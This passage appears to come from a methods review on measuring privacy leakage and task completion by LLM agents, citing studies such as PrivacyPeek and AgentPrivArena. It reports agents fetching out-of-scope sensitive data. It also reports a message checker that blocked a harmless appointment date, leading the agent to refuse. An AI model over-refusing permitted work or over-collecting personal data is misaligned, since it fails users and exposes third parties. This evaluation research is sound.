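An agent that refuses every task never leaks, so some researchers calculate leakage among completed tasks only. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for the data that agents acquire. It checked whether an agent's tool calls in 1,182 synthetic cases returned sensitive data outside the task's scope, such as a patient's home address when the task needed two lab results. Of the measures in these agent studies, this is the closest to disclosure to a remote model, because when an agent runs on a cloud model, the model's provider receives whatever the tools return.

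When Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the share of cases with out-of-scope data rose for all ten agents, by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The increases look small because completed tasks make up most of the full set. GPT-4.1 completed 83.8% of its tasks, and its share rose from 27.8% to 30.8%, which implies a share of only about 12% among its failed tasks.

| Agent | Completed | Out-of-scope data, all tasks | Out-of-scope data, completed tasks | Completed without out-of-scope data |
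|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 39.8% |

The last column is the joint rate, the share of tasks a model completed without acquiring out-of-scope data, calculated as completion × (1 − the rate among completed tasks). Llama-3.2-3B acquired the least out-of-scope data and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most tasks, but GPT-5.1 had the highest joint rate.

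Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more out-of-scope data (Spearman correlation of 0.818 across the ten agents). Every case could be completed with only in-scope data, so the correlation doesn't show that completing more tasks requires acquiring more data. GPT-5.1 had nearly the same completion rate as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the out-of-scope acquisition. The ten agents come from only four model families, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

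Measuring over-disclosure only on completed tasks can skew comparisons between agents. Llama-3.2-3B completed just over half the cases and Claude Sonnet 4 completed most of them, so their over-disclosure rates cover different sets of tasks. If the additional tasks Claude completed were the ones where over-disclosure was most likely, the comparison would be unfair to Claude. A researcher can compare two agents on the tasks that both completed, or use the joint rate, which keeps every task in the denominator.

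### When failure looks like privacy

An agent can fail a task without leaking data by refusing it, stopping early, skipping the tool that would have received the data, or never opening the file that contains it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent hadn't taken the action it concerned, so an agent that never sent an email, for example, got no credit for keeping a diagnosis out of it.

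They reported how often this happened, because dropping those criteria can also inflate an agent's score. In the Korean institute's runs of its own tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria for Model C were not applicable, so its safety score covered a smaller and possibly easier set. Their judge model made the same kind of mistake the rule was meant to prevent. One agent had to summarise software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge model credited it with protecting the secrets, whereas a human reviewer said that the agent's ability to remove secrets remained untested.

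Measures that prevent disclosure can also cause an agent to fail its task. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a second model check an agent's outgoing messages and make them vaguer or block them. In one task, a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The checker rejected two drafts, even though the second gave only the date, and the agent then replied that it couldn't share appointment details there. All three judges found no leak and gave the reply 0 out of 3 for helpfulness.

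An average would not reveal this case. Across five models and 389 tasks, the check cut the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%, while average helpfulness went from 2.60 to 2.59. Wang and Zhang also report the share of replies that scored 0, which was 12.4% without protection and 11.1% with the check. If any higher score counts as completion, the joint rate of completion without a leak was between roughly 41% and 53% without protection and between 71% and 82% with the check. These ranges don't overlap, so the check improved the joint rate regardless of which tasks had leaks, at least by this lenient standard.

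The stage at which a delegated task fails also matters. If the local model crashes before sending anything, the provider learns nothing, but if the remote model refuses after receiving the payload, the user has disclosed the information without getting a result. Logging both as "failed" would hide this difference.

### Money and delay as a third quantity

An option that looks dominated on success and disclosure may still be worth choosing if it is cheaper or faster. Cai, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, extend the weighted sum to include cost:

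W = U − λL − μR − ηG − νS

U is usefulness, L is leakage to the email's recipient, R is the cost of remote calls, G is the cost of local computation, and S is how far the message drifts from its intended meaning. The Greek letters are weights. The study assigns them no values and reports each quantity separately, so readers can choose their own weights.

The agent wrote 149 emails using private mail and notes. In the baseline, a remote model checked each draft and sent rejected ones back to the remote agent for repair. In the alternatives, a small local model rewrote each draft, with or without a remote check afterwards.

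| Set-up | Usable emails | Fully satisfactory emails | Emails with a leak | Remote tokens | Local tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote check only | 85.2% | 43.0% | 11.4% | 8.7 million | 0 |
| Local rewrite only | 89.9% | 34.9% | 5.4% | 5.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Local rewrite and remote check | 92.6% | 39.6% | 4.0% | 7.2 million | 1.1 million |

On usable emails and leaks, combining the local rewrite with the remote check dominates using either alone. Adding the remote check to the local rewrite produced four more usable emails and two fewer with a leak. But the local rewrite alone used 1.8 million fewer remote tokens, a quarter less than the combination, so it is also on the Pareto frontier if token use counts. "Usable" includes emails that only partly did the job. If only fully satisfactory emails count, the remote check alone is on the frontier too.

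The combination used 1.5 million fewer remote tokens than the baseline but added 1.1 million local ones, so it saves money if a local token costs less than about 1.3 times as much as a remote one. Measuring cost only on ordinary requests would have understated the saving, which grew when Cai and colleagues reworded the requests to press for private details. Repairs then raised the baseline's remote tokens by 32%, compared with 2% for the combination.

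They logged running times but published no figures for them, so we can't tell from their study how much delay the privacy gain adds. For payload treatments, delay probably matters more than money, since the remote charges came to a fraction of a cent per task. Minimisation took 1.1 seconds longer per payload than rewriting, and redaction was almost instant. If a point of recovery is worth 0.3 points of success, minimisation leads rewriting by about one point before delay is counted. It loses that lead if we deduct more than about 0.9 points for each second of waiting. Redaction is no longer dominated once speed counts, but at the same weight it would never be the best choice, because sending the payload unchanged scores 3.5 points higher and adds no delay.

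Heavier protection can use many more tokens. The message check in *AgentPrivArena* roughly doubled the number used per task. A privacy prompt alone reduced token use by about a third, because the agent explored less, but it lowered the leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%.

### The figures a report should publish

Readers can apply any of these rules if a report gives the following for every treatment, as well as for the unprotected and local-only conditions:

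- The number of tasks in each of four groups: completed and clean, completed with over-disclosure, failed and clean, and failed with over-disclosure.
- Average leakage severity and recovery rate, calculated separately for completed and failed tasks.
- The number of refusals and early stops, divided into those before and after the payload left the device.
- Remote charges, local computing time and total delay per task, including the slowest tasks as well as the average.

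The report should also state who received the information and what counted as completion and as over-disclosure. A file with one row per task and condition would give readers all the counts and let them compare conditions task by task.
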